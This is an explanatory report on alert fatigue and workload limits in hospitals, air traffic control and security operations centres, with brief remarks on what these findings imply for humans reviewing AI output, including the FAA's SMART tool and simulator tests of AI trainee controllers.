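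The Alabama alerts were poorly targeted. Fewer than one in ten concerned the exact drug on the patient's allergy list, and the rest concerned related drugs. In 70 per cent of cases the patient had already received the drug that set off the alert, and in 52 per cent they had received it after the allergy was recorded. Masud and colleagues suggest that the software could safely suppress many of these alerts, but they presume that patients who received a drug tolerated it.

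Prescribers also overrode 98.5 per cent of alerts about potentially life-threatening reactions, nearly the same share as for milder ones. Almost all the alerts may have been useless, or prescribers may have been clicking without reading. The reasons they entered don't show which. The most common was "Interaction noted, will take precautions", but doctors at the hospital told the researchers that they often expected alerts to be false and picked a meaningless reason, such as the default.

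### When an override is right

A doctor may override an interaction alert because the patient has taken both drugs for years, or because the benefit outweighs a risk that blood tests can monitor. Obeying an alert can be a mistake if it leads the doctor to cancel a drug the patient needs. *Mixed methods study of medication-related decision support alerts experienced during electronic prescribing* describes an English hospital where an alert about blood clots appeared with every drug and blocked the order until the prescriber completed an assessment or pressed the override button. One prescriber forgot to press the button while entering a long list of drugs, and a patient's potassium replacement went unprescribed.

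Pharmacists or doctors usually judge whether overrides were right by reading the patient's chart and comparing the decision with guidelines. Poly and colleagues found that the results depended heavily on the type of alert.

| Type of alert | Overrides that reviewers judged appropriate, range across studies |
|---|---|
| Drug allergy | 63–100% |
| Dose | 44–89% |
| Kidney function | 27–88% |
| Drugs for older patients | 14–57% |
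| Drug interaction | 0–95% |

Reviewers within each study agreed closely, but this shows only that they applied their study's criteria consistently. Differences in criteria between studies may explain part of the spread for interaction alerts.

*Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* examined 496 overrides of drug interaction alerts in primary care, of which the researchers judged 68 per cent appropriate. The inappropriate third is worrying because the practices had already removed many unimportant alerts. Some of the patients in these cases were at higher risk of heart damage or a sharp fall in blood pressure. But the researchers sampled the 62 prescribers with the highest override rates, who may have been less careful than their colleagues.

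Harm seems to be much rarer than inappropriate overriding. In the older studies that van der Sijs reviewed, between 2.3 and 6 per cent of overrides preceded an adverse event. Two of the studies checked whether heeding the alert could have prevented the event. One found that it could have in 0.8 per cent of overrides, and the other found no such cases. Even a rate of 0.8 per cent could add up to many preventable events, since the Alabama hospital logged about 1,900 allergy overrides a week, though its mix of alerts differed from that in the studies.

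An override rate alone can't prove alert fatigue, because it counts right and wrong overrides alike. Researchers also need to know which alerts were correct. One New York hospital in the 2006 review had that information for alerts about doses in patients with kidney disease. Doctors there overrode 68 per cent of all the alerts. They could evidently tell correct alerts from incorrect ones to some extent, but they still overrode 48 per cent of the correct ones.

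### Bedside monitor alarms

A bedside monitor sounds an alarm when a reading such as heart rate or blood oxygen crosses a set limit, or when a sensor fails. The monitor's log records how many alarms sounded but not whether anyone needed to act, so in the most careful studies, researchers film the bedside and clinicians judge each alarm afterwards.

The best-known figures on hospital alarms are old. *Improving the Safety, Effectiveness, and Efficiency of Clinical Alarm Systems* cites earlier estimates of 150 to 400 alarms per intensive care patient per day, of which 86 to 99.5 per cent were false. A 2026 study, *Alarm Fatigue and Missed Nursing Care*, repeats a similar range, 85 to 99 per cent, but for alarms that are "either false or clinically insignificant", so that range also includes nuisance alarms, such as one for a real dip in oxygen that corrects itself within seconds.

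In *Association Between Exposure to Nonactionable Physiologic Monitor Alarms and Response Time* (2015), Bonafide, Lin and colleagues tested whether useless alarms slow nurses down. They filmed 36 nurses for 210 hours at a children's hospital in Philadelphia. They called an alarm actionable if it reported the child's condition correctly and the child needed treatment or a consultation. Of the alarms about patients' condition, 87 per cent in intensive care and 99 per cent on the ward were not actionable.

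The researchers then timed responses to alarms that sounded when no clinician was in the room. They grouped these alarms by how many non-actionable alarms the same child had set off in the previous two hours: fewer than 30, 30 to 79, or at least 80. Nurses took longer to respond when there had been more non-actionable alarms, both in intensive care and on the ward.

This pattern fits the cry-wolf effect, but the nurses might have been slow for other reasons. A nurse with several unstable patients hears more alarms and also has less time to answer them. Another nurse may have just checked a child whose sensor kept slipping and known that the next alarm could wait.

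*Video analysis of factors associated with response time to physiologic monitor alarms* (2017), a larger study by the same group, did not find the link. Bonafide and colleagues filmed 551 hours of care on a medical ward, with 38 nurses and 100 children. Of 11,745 alarms, 50 were actionable. Each child had about 21 alarms an hour, and one that needed action about every 11 hours. A nurse who spent one minute on each alarm would need more than an hour to deal with one hour's alarms from three children.

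The typical response took 10.4 minutes, after statistical adjustment. The number of alarms in the previous two hours that needed no action made no clear difference, but responses took about 6 minutes in the second hour of a shift and 14 in the eighth. Nurses also took longer when the child's family was at the bedside, perhaps because they expected a relative to call for help. They responded to alarms for potentially fatal heart rhythms in little more than a minute, so they weren't ignoring alarms in general. When only one alarm in 235 needs action, a nurse who finishes treating another patient first may be making a sensible choice, but this could delay care when an ordinary-sounding alarm does need action.

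*Effectiveness of application of a manual for improvement of alarms management* reports that, before a training programme, intensive care nurses silenced, delayed, ignored or switched off 61 per cent of alarms without dealing with the cause. Wearable monitors may add to the problem. *Wearable Electronic Monitoring of Vital Signs in Hospitalised Adults*, a 2026 review, found 48 studies that examined alerts from these devices. Thirty reported mainly negative effects, such as extra work and interruptions, and 14 reported positive ones.

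### Interruptions by people and phones

In *Workflow interruption and nurses' mental workload in electronic health record tasks*, Shan, Shang and colleagues (2023) followed nurses for 145 shifts at a Chinese teaching hospital and recorded each interruption. They saw 2,871 interruptions during record work, about 14 an hour, or 20 a shift. Record work took an average of 85 minutes per shift, but nurses spent 52 of those minutes on the tasks that interrupted them and about 33 on the records themselves.

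Other nurses caused 36 per cent of the interruptions, patients caused 27 per cent, and nurses interrupting themselves accounted for 13 per cent. Telephones and equipment alarms together accounted for less than 4 per cent, so quieter devices would hardly have changed the total. The nurses nearly always stopped work for a patient, but they handled more than half of their colleagues' interruptions while continuing to work on the record.

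Nymoen, Tran and colleagues (2021), in *Emergency department physicians' distribution of time in the fast paced-workflow*, followed 31 doctors in an Oslo emergency department for 91 hours and counted far fewer interruptions, at four an hour. Part of the difference arises because the Oslo observers counted an interruption only if something external made the doctor stop the current task. If Shan's team had left out self-interruptions and those that nurses handled while working, their rate would have been about 8.5 an hour. Comparisons between hospitals mean little unless the observers used the same rules for counting interruptions.

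Shan and colleagues also recorded 158 errors and near errors, 68 per cent of which the nurses corrected themselves. Nurses who switched tasks more often tended to make more errors, but the correlation was weak. Longer record sessions were associated with a higher mental workload, and a higher workload was associated with more errors. It's hard to tell what caused what, because correcting a mistake makes a session longer, and a longer session leaves more time for interruptions.

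Interruptions are more clearly linked to errors in prescribing. In a study published in 2018, Johanna Westbrook and colleagues observed 36 emergency doctors at an Australian hospital. Twenty-eight of them wrote 239 medication orders containing 208 errors. The error rate was 2.8 times as high when someone interrupted the doctor during prescribing (95 per cent confidence interval 1.2 to 6.5). Workload, as the researchers measured it, had no significant effect. This is better evidence than a comparison of busy and quiet wards, because the interruptions happened during the prescribing itself. They may still not explain the whole increase, since a very sick patient can cause both more phone calls and more complicated orders.

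van der Sijs cites an older British study in which 57 per cent of prescribing errors happened when doctors had the right plan but carried it out wrongly because they were busy or had been interrupted. That resembles the laboratory finding that interruptions make people lose their place without harming their judgement.

### Overload, habit or effort

Researchers disagree about why staff stop paying attention to alerts. Some blame overload, where staff have too much information and too little time to sort it. Others think staff become desensitised and respond less to an alert the more often they see it, even when they aren't busy.

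*Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017) compared these accounts using logs from 112 primary care clinicians in and around New York. Clinicians were 30 per cent less likely to accept a reminder for each extra one they received per visit, and also less likely when more of the reminders were repeats about the same patient. But clinicians who saw more patients in a year accepted reminders about as often as the rest. Acceptance of newly introduced reminders didn't decline over the following months, as it should have if clinicians were becoming desensitised.

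The study therefore links low acceptance to the quantity and repetition of alerts, not to the amount of other work. Its measure of workload was crude, though, because a clinician with an average number of patients over the year could still have very busy mornings and dismiss every alert then. The test of desensitisation used only six reminders. Clinicians accepted under 1 per cent of drug alerts, so that rate could hardly fall further.

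The pattern in other logs looks more like desensitisation. *Temporal Change in Alert Override Rate* found that overrides at one hospital increased over 18 months, especially among doctors who received many alerts. *Clinical Decision Support Systems for Drug Allergy Checking* reported that the share of allergy alerts overridden at two other hospitals rose from 83.3 per cent in 2004 to 87.6 per cent in 2013. However, override rates would also rise if doctors stayed just as attentive but the alerts became less useful, for instance because outdated allergies accumulated in the records.

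Logs don't record what doctors are thinking, so Newton, Bamgboje-Ayodele and colleagues (2026) interviewed 20 junior doctors at ten Australian hospitals for *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals*. Much of what the doctors said supports the overload account. They reported paying less attention to alerts on ward rounds, on after-hours shifts and when several alerts appeared at once. One doctor who didn't usually feel alert fatigue said it "comes in waves when I'm quite busy".

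Other answers were more consistent with habit. Doctors recognised an alert from its title or layout and cancelled it before reading the rest. One said that colours and fonts make no difference "once you've had it pop up 20 times in one day". Some began reading alerts again after a mistake or a change of role, then stopped again when nothing went wrong for a while.

The doctors often didn't find it tiring to dismiss familiar alerts. They complained more about alerts that took effort to understand, such as allergy and interaction warnings that looked alike. Some eventually dismissed these too, to avoid the effort. This suggests that doctors also override an alert when understanding it takes more effort than it seems to be worth, even if there are few other alerts.

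Overload is therefore only part of the explanation. A lighter workload would help a doctor who wants to read the alerts and has no time, but it might do little for one who has learned that a particular alert never matters. The interviews can't show how common each pattern is, because the doctors were volunteers, the researchers had no logs to compare with their accounts, and nobody can describe an alert they failed to notice. They do show why response times are hard to interpret. A doctor who dismisses an alert in two seconds may have recognised it correctly or not read it, and one who takes 30 seconds may be thinking carefully or confused.

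### How staff cope

Junior doctors learn which alerts to dismiss partly by watching others. They told Newton and colleagues that they saw others click through alerts with obvious irritation, and that they asked senior doctors how to respond. This quickly teaches them which alerts are useless, but it can also spread a bad habit through a team. Alerts that went to several people got less attention, because each doctor could assume someone else would deal with them. Doctors also judged an alert's importance by how easy it was to dismiss, and one reasoned that a vital alert wouldn't have a "not now" button.

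Another way to cope is to save up tasks and alerts and deal with them together. Some nurses in Shan's study did their record-keeping after their shift. One of the Australian doctors wanted a single alert once all of a patient's blood tests were back, instead of having to keep checking. Van der Sijs suggests that a pharmacist could review less urgent alerts once a day and bring the doctor a proposal. Batching protects concentration, but it is safe only if someone has correctly decided which items can wait.

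Staff also find ways around the software. A doctor can bypass the safety checks by typing an order as free text. In some trials of wearable monitors, staff switched alarms off because earlier experience had exhausted the nurses. These workarounds may make the override rate look better, because checks that don't run produce no alerts to override.

At the end of a shift, hospital staff have to condense what they know about their patients into a short handover. In 2009, Leora Horwitz and colleagues published an analysis of 503 handovers between hospital doctors in the United States, half of which took 35 seconds or less per patient. A year later, Vivian Chang and colleagues published a study of first-year doctors in a children's hospital. They asked the outgoing doctor for the most important piece of information about each patient, then asked the incoming doctor what they had heard. In 60 per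 cent of cases that information hadn't got across, although the outgoing doctors generally believed it had. The incoming doctor, like the reader of an AI summary, can't easily tell what is missing.

### Sepsis alerts in use

Sepsis prediction adds more alerts to this workload. The Epic Sepsis Model, made by a large US supplier of health records, was already in use at hundreds of hospitals when Andrew Wong and colleagues tested it on 38,455 hospital stays in Michigan. They reported in 2021 that, at the alert threshold they examined, the model flagged 18 per cent of patients but missed 67 per cent of those who developed sepsis. Only 12 per cent of the flagged patients had sepsis, so staff would have had to assess about eight patients to find one case.

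TREWS, the program whose alerts a doctor must confirm or dismiss, did better in a 2022 study led by Katharine Henry. Over two years at five hospitals, it flagged 82 per cent of 9,805 sepsis cases. Clinicians evaluated 89 per cent of its alerts and confirmed 38 per cent of those. The high evaluation rate suggests that busy hospitals can get staff to look at alerts. The two tools aren't directly comparable, because the studies defined sepsis differently and a clinician's confirmation can be wrong.

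In a companion study, patients with sepsis were less likely to die if a clinician confirmed the alert within three hours. But the hospitals didn't assign response times at random. Clinicians may have responded faster when they had fewer patients or when the signs of sepsis were more obvious, and either could have affected survival.

A randomised trial has since supported a simpler kind of alert. Yaseen Arabi and colleagues introduced electronic sepsis screening in random order across 45 hospital wards in Saudi Arabia, and compared about 60,000 patients admitted before and after the change (*JAMA*, 2025). The risk of dying in hospital within 90 days was about 15 per cent lower with the alerts. The software used a fixed rule based on breathing, blood pressure and alertness, so the trial doesn't show whether a prediction model would save more lives or fewer. The Michigan figures are out of date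 for Epic's product, because the company has since released a version that hospitals can train on their own patients' data.

Newton and colleagues suggest that if AI alerts are usually right, hurried doctors may accept them as automatically as they now dismiss drug alerts. As far as the researchers knew, the doctors they interviewed had used only rule-based alerts, so this prediction still needs to be tested on a working ward.

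## Alerts and workload limits in air traffic control

Most conflict alerts give air traffic controllers no information they need, but the most direct test so far found no sign that this makes controllers miss real conflicts. Controllers watch the traffic themselves and often act before an alert appears. Air traffic organisations also try to limit how much traffic each controller handles.

### How a conflict alert works

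Conflict-alert software uses radar data on each aircraft's position, speed and direction to project its path over a short period ahead, called the *look-ahead time*. If the projected paths bring two aircraft closer than a set distance during that period, the software raises an alert.

Suppose two aircraft are flying towards each other at the same height, each at 480 knots, and the software alerts the controller when it predicts a gap of less than five nautical miles within the next 75 seconds. The aircraft close at 16 miles a minute, or 20 miles in 75 seconds, so the alert starts when they are 25 miles apart. When they are 26 miles apart, a controller who has already seen the problem tells one pilot to turn. The alert starts less than four seconds later, while the controller and pilot are still talking, and continues until the aircraft has turned and the radar has picked up the change.

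Alerts also appear when there was never a conflict, because a simple projection leaves out what the pilots are about to do. *Human Factors Analysis of Safety Alerts in Air Traffic Control* (Allendoerfer, Friedman-Berg and Pai, 2007) gives the example of two aircraft heading for the same point, one of which is due to turn away in 12 seconds. In other cases, a pilot has agreed to keep another aircraft in sight and stay clear of it, but the controller has noted this only on paper, where the software can't use it.

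A shorter look-ahead time would prevent some of these alerts, because more aircraft would have turned before the software projected a conflict. But it would also leave controllers less time to deal with real conflicts.

### How controllers responded in the 2007 study

In two US incidents in early 2006, a mid-air collision and a near miss with an antenna, controllers seemed not to have noticed the alerts or acted on them properly. Managers at the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) asked for a study. Allendoerfer and colleagues collected alert logs and voice recordings from five en route centres, which handle aircraft between airports, and 17 terminal facilities, which handle aircraft near airports. They then checked whether controllers had spoken to a pilot or another controller to address each problem.

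Researchers examined responses to 607 conflict alerts and 178 low-altitude warnings, which indicate that an aircraft may be getting too close to the ground or an obstacle.

| | Conflict alerts, en route | Conflict alerts, terminal | Low-altitude warnings, en route | Low-altitude warnings, terminal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number examined | 231 | 376 | 46 | 132 |
| No response | 62% | 44% | 91% | 61% |
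| Estimated share unnecessary | 87% | 81% | 97% | 87% |

Controllers often responded to a problem before the alert started. Of the 394 aircraft that received a response to a conflict, 67 per cent received it before the alert. For low-altitude problems, it was 68 per cent of 56 aircraft.

The estimates in the last row include both alerts that got no response and alerts that came after the controller had acted. Controllers did not respond to 62 per cent of en route conflict alerts. Counting 67 per cent of the other 38 per cent as alerts that came after the controller had acted adds about 25 percentage points, for a total of 87 per cent.

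Many alerts were too brief to have helped. Allendoerfer and colleagues calculated that a controller's response needs at least 20 seconds to take effect, but 31 per cent of en route conflict alerts ended within 12 seconds and 36 per cent of terminal ones within 15 seconds. Flights with special arrangements, such as military aircraft in airspace reserved for them, made up 52 per cent of the aircraft in en route conflict alerts.

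Even when the alert came first, controllers typically waited 78 seconds before telling a pilot about the other aircraft, and 88 seconds before giving an instruction such as a turn. They apparently preferred to see how the situation developed before changing anyone's route.

The estimate of 81 to 87 per cent may be too high. Some controllers told a pilot about nearby traffic before the alert and changed the aircraft's path after it, and the alert may have prompted the change. An alert can also make a controller check something that turns out to be harmless, and voice recordings don't show where a controller looked.

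None of the 1,573 conflict alerts and 480 low-altitude warnings in the wider sample led to an operational error, in which a controller lets an aircraft get closer to another aircraft or an obstacle than the rules allow. The sample could still have missed rare failures. If one conflict alert in 1,000 led to an error, a sample of 1,573 would have about a one in five chance of containing none.

Allendoerfer and colleagues urged the FAA to make reducing nuisance alerts a top priority. They proposed displays that become more noticeable as a conflict gets closer, and a snooze button that lets an alert return if the situation gets worse. Controllers could already switch off individual alerts but had little reason to, because many ended on their own within seconds and controllers worried about being blamed for silencing one that mattered. In the 1990s, someone at one facility muffled the low-altitude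 alarm with paper and masking tape.

### Why a second study gave different advice

Wickens, Rice and colleagues (2009), in *False alerts in air traffic control conflict alerting system*, tested whether false alerts had a cry-wolf effect, leading controllers to ignore the system. They used radar tracks to study 495 conflict alerts at en route centres and judged 45 per cent of them false, with rates ranging from 28 to 58 per cent. If there were a cry-wolf effect, controllers at the centres with the most false alerts should have missed more true ones or responded to them later.

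Wickens and colleagues found that air traffic control centres with more false alerts had more alerts without a response, but found no evidence that controllers there were ignoring true alerts. An earlier analysis, *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control*, found no link between false alerts and losses of separation at five facilities. Wickens and colleagues concluded that the FAA didn't need to change the alert software substantially.

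Allendoerfer and colleagues counted alerts that gave the controller no useful information, including correct alerts about conflicts the controller was already resolving, whereas Wickens and colleagues counted false alerts. If both results applied to the same 100 en route alerts, 45 would be false, at least another 42 would be correct but unnecessary, and at most 13 would be useful.

The 2007 study also didn't measure whether nuisance alerts made controllers miss real conflicts. Allendoerfer and colleagues inferred this danger from research in other settings, including hospitals and driving. They cited a 2005 finding by Christopher Wickens and Stephen Dixon that people do better without an automated aid if it is right less than 70 per cent of the time. The 81 to 87 per cent estimate doesn't show that the system falls below this threshold, because an alert about a conflict the controller is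 already fixing is right even though it is unnecessary.

The 2009 study is therefore better evidence on the cry-wolf effect, at least for en route centres. It still can't rule the effect out, because the lowest false-alert rate at any centre was 28 per cent. If that is enough to make controllers distrust alerts, all the centres might have been equally affected. Nuisance alerts may also be worth reducing simply because they interrupt controllers.

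Controllers may have avoided a cry-wolf effect because they didn't need the alert to find most conflicts. They could see both aircraft on the radar and often changed a flight's path before the alert. They depended more on the system to find conflicts that were harder to visualise, but were less likely to act on its alerts for these. Wickens and colleagues suggested adapting the system to help with such conflicts.

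### Later measurements of false alerts

Giving alerting software more information about where aircraft are going can reduce false alerts. In *Tactical Separation and Safety Alerting System for Terminal Airspace*, Tang describes a NASA prototype that adds flight plans, published routes and height restrictions to the radar data. In 12 simulated 40-minute sessions, about 8 per cent of the prototype's standard-separation alerts were false.

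Tang also compared the prototype with the existing conflict alert on a day of real traffic around Dallas. The existing system raised 39 conflict alerts involving flights at the two main airports, and Tang estimated that 85 per cent were false. In 12 of the 39, the system projected an aircraft straight across a runway's approach path when it was about to turn onto that path. In 14 others, it projected one through a height restriction that the pilot was going to obey. The prototype raised no alert in any of these 26 cases.

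The 8 and 85 per cent figures aren't directly comparable, because they come from different traffic and different kinds of alert. On the Dallas traffic, the prototype raised 44 alerts of its own. Tang judged that 16 of these would disappear if the system had more information about the flights, such as the heights controllers had assigned. Controllers would have to type in some of that information, which would take up part of the time they saved. The prototype also gave less than ten seconds' warning in about a fifth of the simulated losses of separation, although Tang attributes some of these short warnings to artefacts of the simulation.

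False-alarm rates can be much higher when the position data are faulty. Diack, Blundell and Li (2024), in *The Impacts of Systematic False Alarms on Air Traffic Controllers' Situation Awareness*, examined 315 conflict alerts recorded in West African upper airspace over 11 months. Three experienced controllers reviewed the alerts and found that 313 were false. In 229 cases there was only one aircraft, which the system displayed twice because its radar position didn't match the position the aircraft broadcast. In another 29 there was no aircraft at either position.

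Most of the remaining false alerts seem to have occurred because controllers deleted a flight's record shortly before it left their airspace, probably to reduce the number of flights they had to manage. The system then miscalculated the flight's separation from other traffic.

Diack and colleagues also surveyed 26 controllers. Nineteen said the false alerts increased their workload, and ten said the alerts reduced their situation awareness. Seven said they usually silenced the alerts immediately, while the rest analysed them first. These answers suggest that a cry-wolf effect may appear when nearly every alert is false, but the study didn't observe how controllers responded to the two real alerts. The alerts came less than once a day on average, so people can lose trust in a system even when its alerts are infrequent.

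The FAA has also tested the simplest remedy for nuisance alerts, a shorter look-ahead time. Its *Getting the Timing Right on CAs* describes an eight-week simulation with controllers from several facilities, who didn't know which setting was in use. A small field study in 2018 had suggested that cutting the time from 40 seconds to 30 or 35 might reduce nuisance alerts in terminal airspace without reducing safety. The FAA planned to publish the simulation results in the first half of 2024 and use them to decide whether to change the setting.

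Cutting the warning from 40 seconds to 30 would remove much of the controller's thinking time. According to research that Allendoerfer and colleagues cite, controllers and pilots take about 11 seconds to exchange an instruction, and an aircraft that is about to land takes another 10 to 12 seconds to level off and start climbing. The controller would therefore have about eight seconds to notice the alert and decide what to do, instead of about 18.

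### Limiting the load on each controller

Conflict alerts are a backup, so air traffic organisations mainly protect controllers from overload by managing the amount of traffic. They estimate how many aircraft each sector's team can handle. The FAA bases its starting figure for an en route sector on how long flights take to cross it. If the average crossing takes six minutes, the figure is ten aircraft at once. At that level, a new aircraft enters every 36 seconds on average, so a controller working alone has that long for each one.

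The aircraft count is a crude measure of workload. Ten aircraft cruising at steady heights need much less attention than ten that are climbing, descending and avoiding thunderstorms. Facilities can therefore adjust the figure, and may lower it when they are short of staff or equipment has failed.

When a sector gets busy, a supervisor can split it between two teams or assign a second controller to help. At quiet times, the supervisor combines sectors or positions so that one person covers several. This saves staff but leaves less spare capacity if traffic suddenly increases. One controller was covering two combined positions when an airliner and an army helicopter collided near Washington in January 2025. Splitting a sector late is also risky, because the controller has to brief a colleague while still handling all the traffic.

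Flow management reduces traffic before it reaches the sector. Traffic managers can hold flights on the ground, increase the spacing between them or route them around a busy area. The FAA (2025) lists controller staffing, severe weather and closed runways among the constraints that can make this necessary. Aircraft can't wait in the air indefinitely, so holding them at the departure airport is safer. A manager of people reviewing an AI system's output could similarly slow the system down when too few reviewers are available.

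Limits on working time protect controllers from fatigue. US regulations prohibit tower controllers from working more than ten hours in a row, except in an emergency. The UK has long required at least 30 minutes of breaks for every two hours of controlling.

Each break requires a handover to another controller. Under FAA procedures, the incoming controller studies the displays and listens to the traffic. The outgoing controller then gives a briefing from a checklist and answers questions. After the incoming controller has clearly taken responsibility, the outgoing one checks that the briefing left nothing out. In the hospital study of handovers, doctors often didn't realise that the most important information had failed to get across. Controllers have a better chance of noticing a gap because they can compare the briefing with the live traffic.

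Controllers also work from summaries called flight strips. Each strip shows one flight's main details, such as its call sign, aircraft type, route and assigned height, on a narrow piece of paper or part of a screen. British trainees use paper strips to record their instructions and look for possible conflicts, according to *Human-in-the-Loop Testing of AI Agents for Air Traffic Control* (Carvell, Thomas and colleagues, 2026). A strip can leave out something important, as an AI summary can, but the controller updates it personally and can check it against the radar.

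Some of these protections are rules, while others depend on a supervisor or traffic manager. In the United States, they divide roughly as follows.

| Protection | Set by rule | Left to judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Sector traffic figure | How to calculate the starting figure | Whether to act when traffic is likely to exceed it |
| Splitting and combining | Which positions a controller is qualified to work | When to split or combine them |
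| Flow management | Following a restriction once it is in force | Whether to impose one |
| Working time | Maximum hours and minimum rest | When to give most breaks |
| Handover | The steps and the checklist | How much to explain beyond the checklist |
| Flight strips | What to record and where | How to arrange the strips |

The sector traffic figure is a prompt to check the workload, not a legal maximum. A supervisor can let a sector exceed it if the team seems able to cope, and may have to if nobody else is available.

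### AI in traffic planning

The FAA's new AI tool, SMART (Strategic Management of Airspace, Routes and Trajectories), helps manage traffic flow and doesn't control aircraft. The agency began using it around Washington on 21 September 2026. Ryan (2026), in *FAA Launches AI-Supported Air Traffic Tool*, reports that SMART combines about 200 streams of data, including weather, flight paths and controller staffing, to predict congestion hours or days ahead. On 10 November, the FAA announced that it was expanding SMART to all 22 of its en route centres.

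People review SMART's recommendations at several stages, as Ryan (2026) describes in *FAA Expands AI-Assisted Traffic Management Nationwide*. FAA specialists in Washington analyse its output and send recommendations to the national command centre in Virginia. The command centre passes them to individual facilities, where local managers decide whether to use them. Controllers remain responsible for keeping aircraft apart.

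SMART has humans in the loop, and they can have hours to decide, whereas a controller responding to a conflict alert has less than two minutes. But each reviewer may leave the checking to the others. A local manager may know the sector best but have little time to examine the data behind the advice.

According to the FAA, SMART helped reroute 180 flights in its first seven weeks, saving an average of ten minutes and nearly 80 gallons of fuel per flight. That is fewer than four flights a day, so reviewers may face a much heavier workload now that the system covers the whole country. The savings don't show how often SMART gave bad advice or whether reviewers noticed.

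More than two dozen members of Congress asked the FAA on 9 October to suspend the rollout until it had answered questions about safety evaluations, training and oversight. They also asked for details of a planned 90-day evaluation. The FAA announced the national expansion 50 days after the launch, without addressing their questions about testing and training. *Transportation works to ease fears about new AI air traffic control tool* (Graham, 2026) reports that Representative Don Beyer, a sceptic, had said earlier that a conversation with the head of the FAA eased some of his worries.

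The US transportation secretary, Sean Duffy, said SMART would reduce stress on controllers. It could do so by preventing sudden peaks in traffic. But the FAA's *SMART One Pager* says the system will support growth in aviation and make the most of existing airspace. If airlines use the extra capacity for more flights, controllers could be as busy as before.

### Testing AI agents as trainee controllers

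Researchers in the UK are using simulations to test AI agents that do the controller's job. Carvell and colleagues assess the agents with exercises from the five-month basic course at NATS, the company that runs much of the UK's air traffic control. The agents can practise on about 30 exercises and then take three half-hour tests they haven't seen.

Instructors watch each test and grade the agent's safety, control of aircraft, planning and coordination with neighbouring sectors on a four-point scale. They explain the grades in a written report. A certified assessor reads all the reports and decides whether the agent's performance is satisfactory in each area. An agent that is unsatisfactory in any area fails. There is no fixed pass mark, because the assessor has to distinguish an isolated slip from a repeated fault in technique.

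Carvell and colleagues tried the method on two prototypes. Hawk follows rules based on interviews with experts, training materials and instructors' comments. Falcon generates possible flight paths and repeatedly adjusts them to find a safe and efficient plan. To check whether instructors grade consistently, the researchers had at least seven of them independently assess each of 19 runs, some performed by agents and some by human trainees.

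The tests are more realistic than many measures of AI performance, but they cover only the basics of the job. They leave out human factors such as resilience after a mistake. They also leave out radio conversation, because the agents send commands directly to the simulator. The instructors have only the agent to watch, so the tests don't measure whether a busy controller could notice an agent's mistake and take over in time.

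One of the course's standards is that trainees give instructions that should keep aircraft safely apart even if the controller gives no more. For example, if one aircraft has to climb towards another's path, the trainee can stop its climb 1,000 feet below the other aircraft and clear it to go higher only once the two have passed. If an AI agent worked this way, a supervisor who had to answer a phone call would have more time to return before anything became dangerous.

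## Alert handling in security operations centres

Analysts in a security operations centre (SOC) learn about most attacks from alerts, then search through logs to work out what happened. They can't watch an attack directly, whereas an air traffic controller can check the radar to see whether two aircraft are really converging.

### The path of one alert

Suppose an employee's account logs in from London at 9.00 and from Singapore at 9.40. A tool that monitors logins raises an alert, because nobody can travel that far in 40 minutes. The alert goes to the SOC's security information and event management (SIEM) software, which collects alerts and logs from across the organisation and combines them according to rules. If the same account has just downloaded hundreds of files, a rule might merge the two events into one urgent warning. Analysts interviewed for *99% False Positives* (Alahmadi, Axon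 and Martinovic, 2022) trusted these combined warnings more than alerts from a single tool, partly because they had designed the rules themselves.

The warning becomes a ticket, on which analysts record what they find and decide. *Matched and Mismatched SOCs* (Kokulu, Soneji and colleagues, 2019) describes how the tiers usually divide the work. A first-tier analyst looks for an innocent explanation, such as a virtual private network (VPN) that makes a connection in London appear to come from Singapore. The analyst closes the ticket if there is one, and passes it to the second tier if there isn't or if the case is too difficult. Second-tier analysts work out which systems the intruder has reached and can disable the account. Large organisations may have a third tier that hunts for intruders no alert has revealed.

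SOCs expect the lower tiers to work faster, since the complicated cases move up. One manager told Kokulu and colleagues that the SOC had 30 minutes to contain an attack at the highest priority, one hour at the next, and two, 24 and 48 hours at the three below that. Staff met these targets 87 per cent of the time. The limit covers the whole response, so a first-tier analyst who spends 20 minutes on a top-priority ticket leaves ten minutes for everyone else.

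Many organisations pay an outside company to run their SOC. The company's analysts often can't disable an account and have to notify the customer instead. According to an engineer in Alahmadi's study, most analysts are afraid not to report something, so they pass on a lot of alerts. The customer then has to do much of the sorting.

### What playbooks, rules and notes can hide

A playbook is a written procedure for one type of alert. Under a playbook for the Singapore login, the analyst might check for a VPN and look at the employee's travel plans, then close the ticket if either explains the alert. These checks take a few minutes, but an analyst who relied on them would clear an intruder who had broken in through the company's own VPN. Outsourced SOCs depend heavily on playbooks because each customer wants something different, while an analyst in a small in-house SOC can ask a colleague.

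A suppression rule keeps alerts of a known harmless kind out of the queue, but it can also hide real attacks. One of Alahmadi's interviewees had a customer that sold a piece of furniture called a drop table. "Drop table" is also a database command that deletes data, and attackers try to insert it into websites, so every sale set off an alert. The SOC couldn't switch the alert off without also hiding real attacks. A manager in Kokulu's study could have tuned out every false positive, but expected to "miss some of the true positives." Suppression rules can also become outdated. A rule that ignores logins from a certain VPN will keep hiding them after the company has stopped using that VPN.

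Teams use shift notes to hand over unfinished work. A note that reads "Singapore logins are the new VPN, ignore" saves the night shift from repeating an investigation, but it doesn't show whether the day shift checked every login or only the first three. A missing note wastes time. One SOC investigated a flood of strange network traffic before finding out that colleagues had installed a new security tool without telling anyone.

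### What analysts mean by a false positive

Alahmadi and colleagues surveyed 20 SOC practitioners online and interviewed 21 analysts, engineers and managers at seven SOCs, five in the UK, one in Bulgaria and one in India. The title of their paper comes from a lead analyst, who told them that "99% of the alarms we generate are false positives" and that staff still had to look at them. The figure was an estimate made in conversation, but it has since been cited as a statistic, as happened with the range for drug alert overrides. *CORTEX*, a paper on AI triage by Wei, Tay and colleagues (2025), cites it as an empirical finding of "false-positive rates approaching 99%".

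The interviews also showed that analysts use "false positive" for two things. Sometimes the tool is wrong and nothing relevant has happened. More often, according to the interviewees, the tool has correctly detected what it was designed to detect, but the organisation has a legitimate reason for it. One analyst called this a *benign trigger*. For example, a tool may keep reporting outdated versions of the programming language Java at a company that needs them for old software. A more accurate detector would still report them, because they are installed.

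A benign trigger is what aviation calls a nuisance alert, but it can point to a real weakness. A company that accepts the risk of running old software can still be attacked through it, and by then its analysts may have learned to ignore warnings about it.

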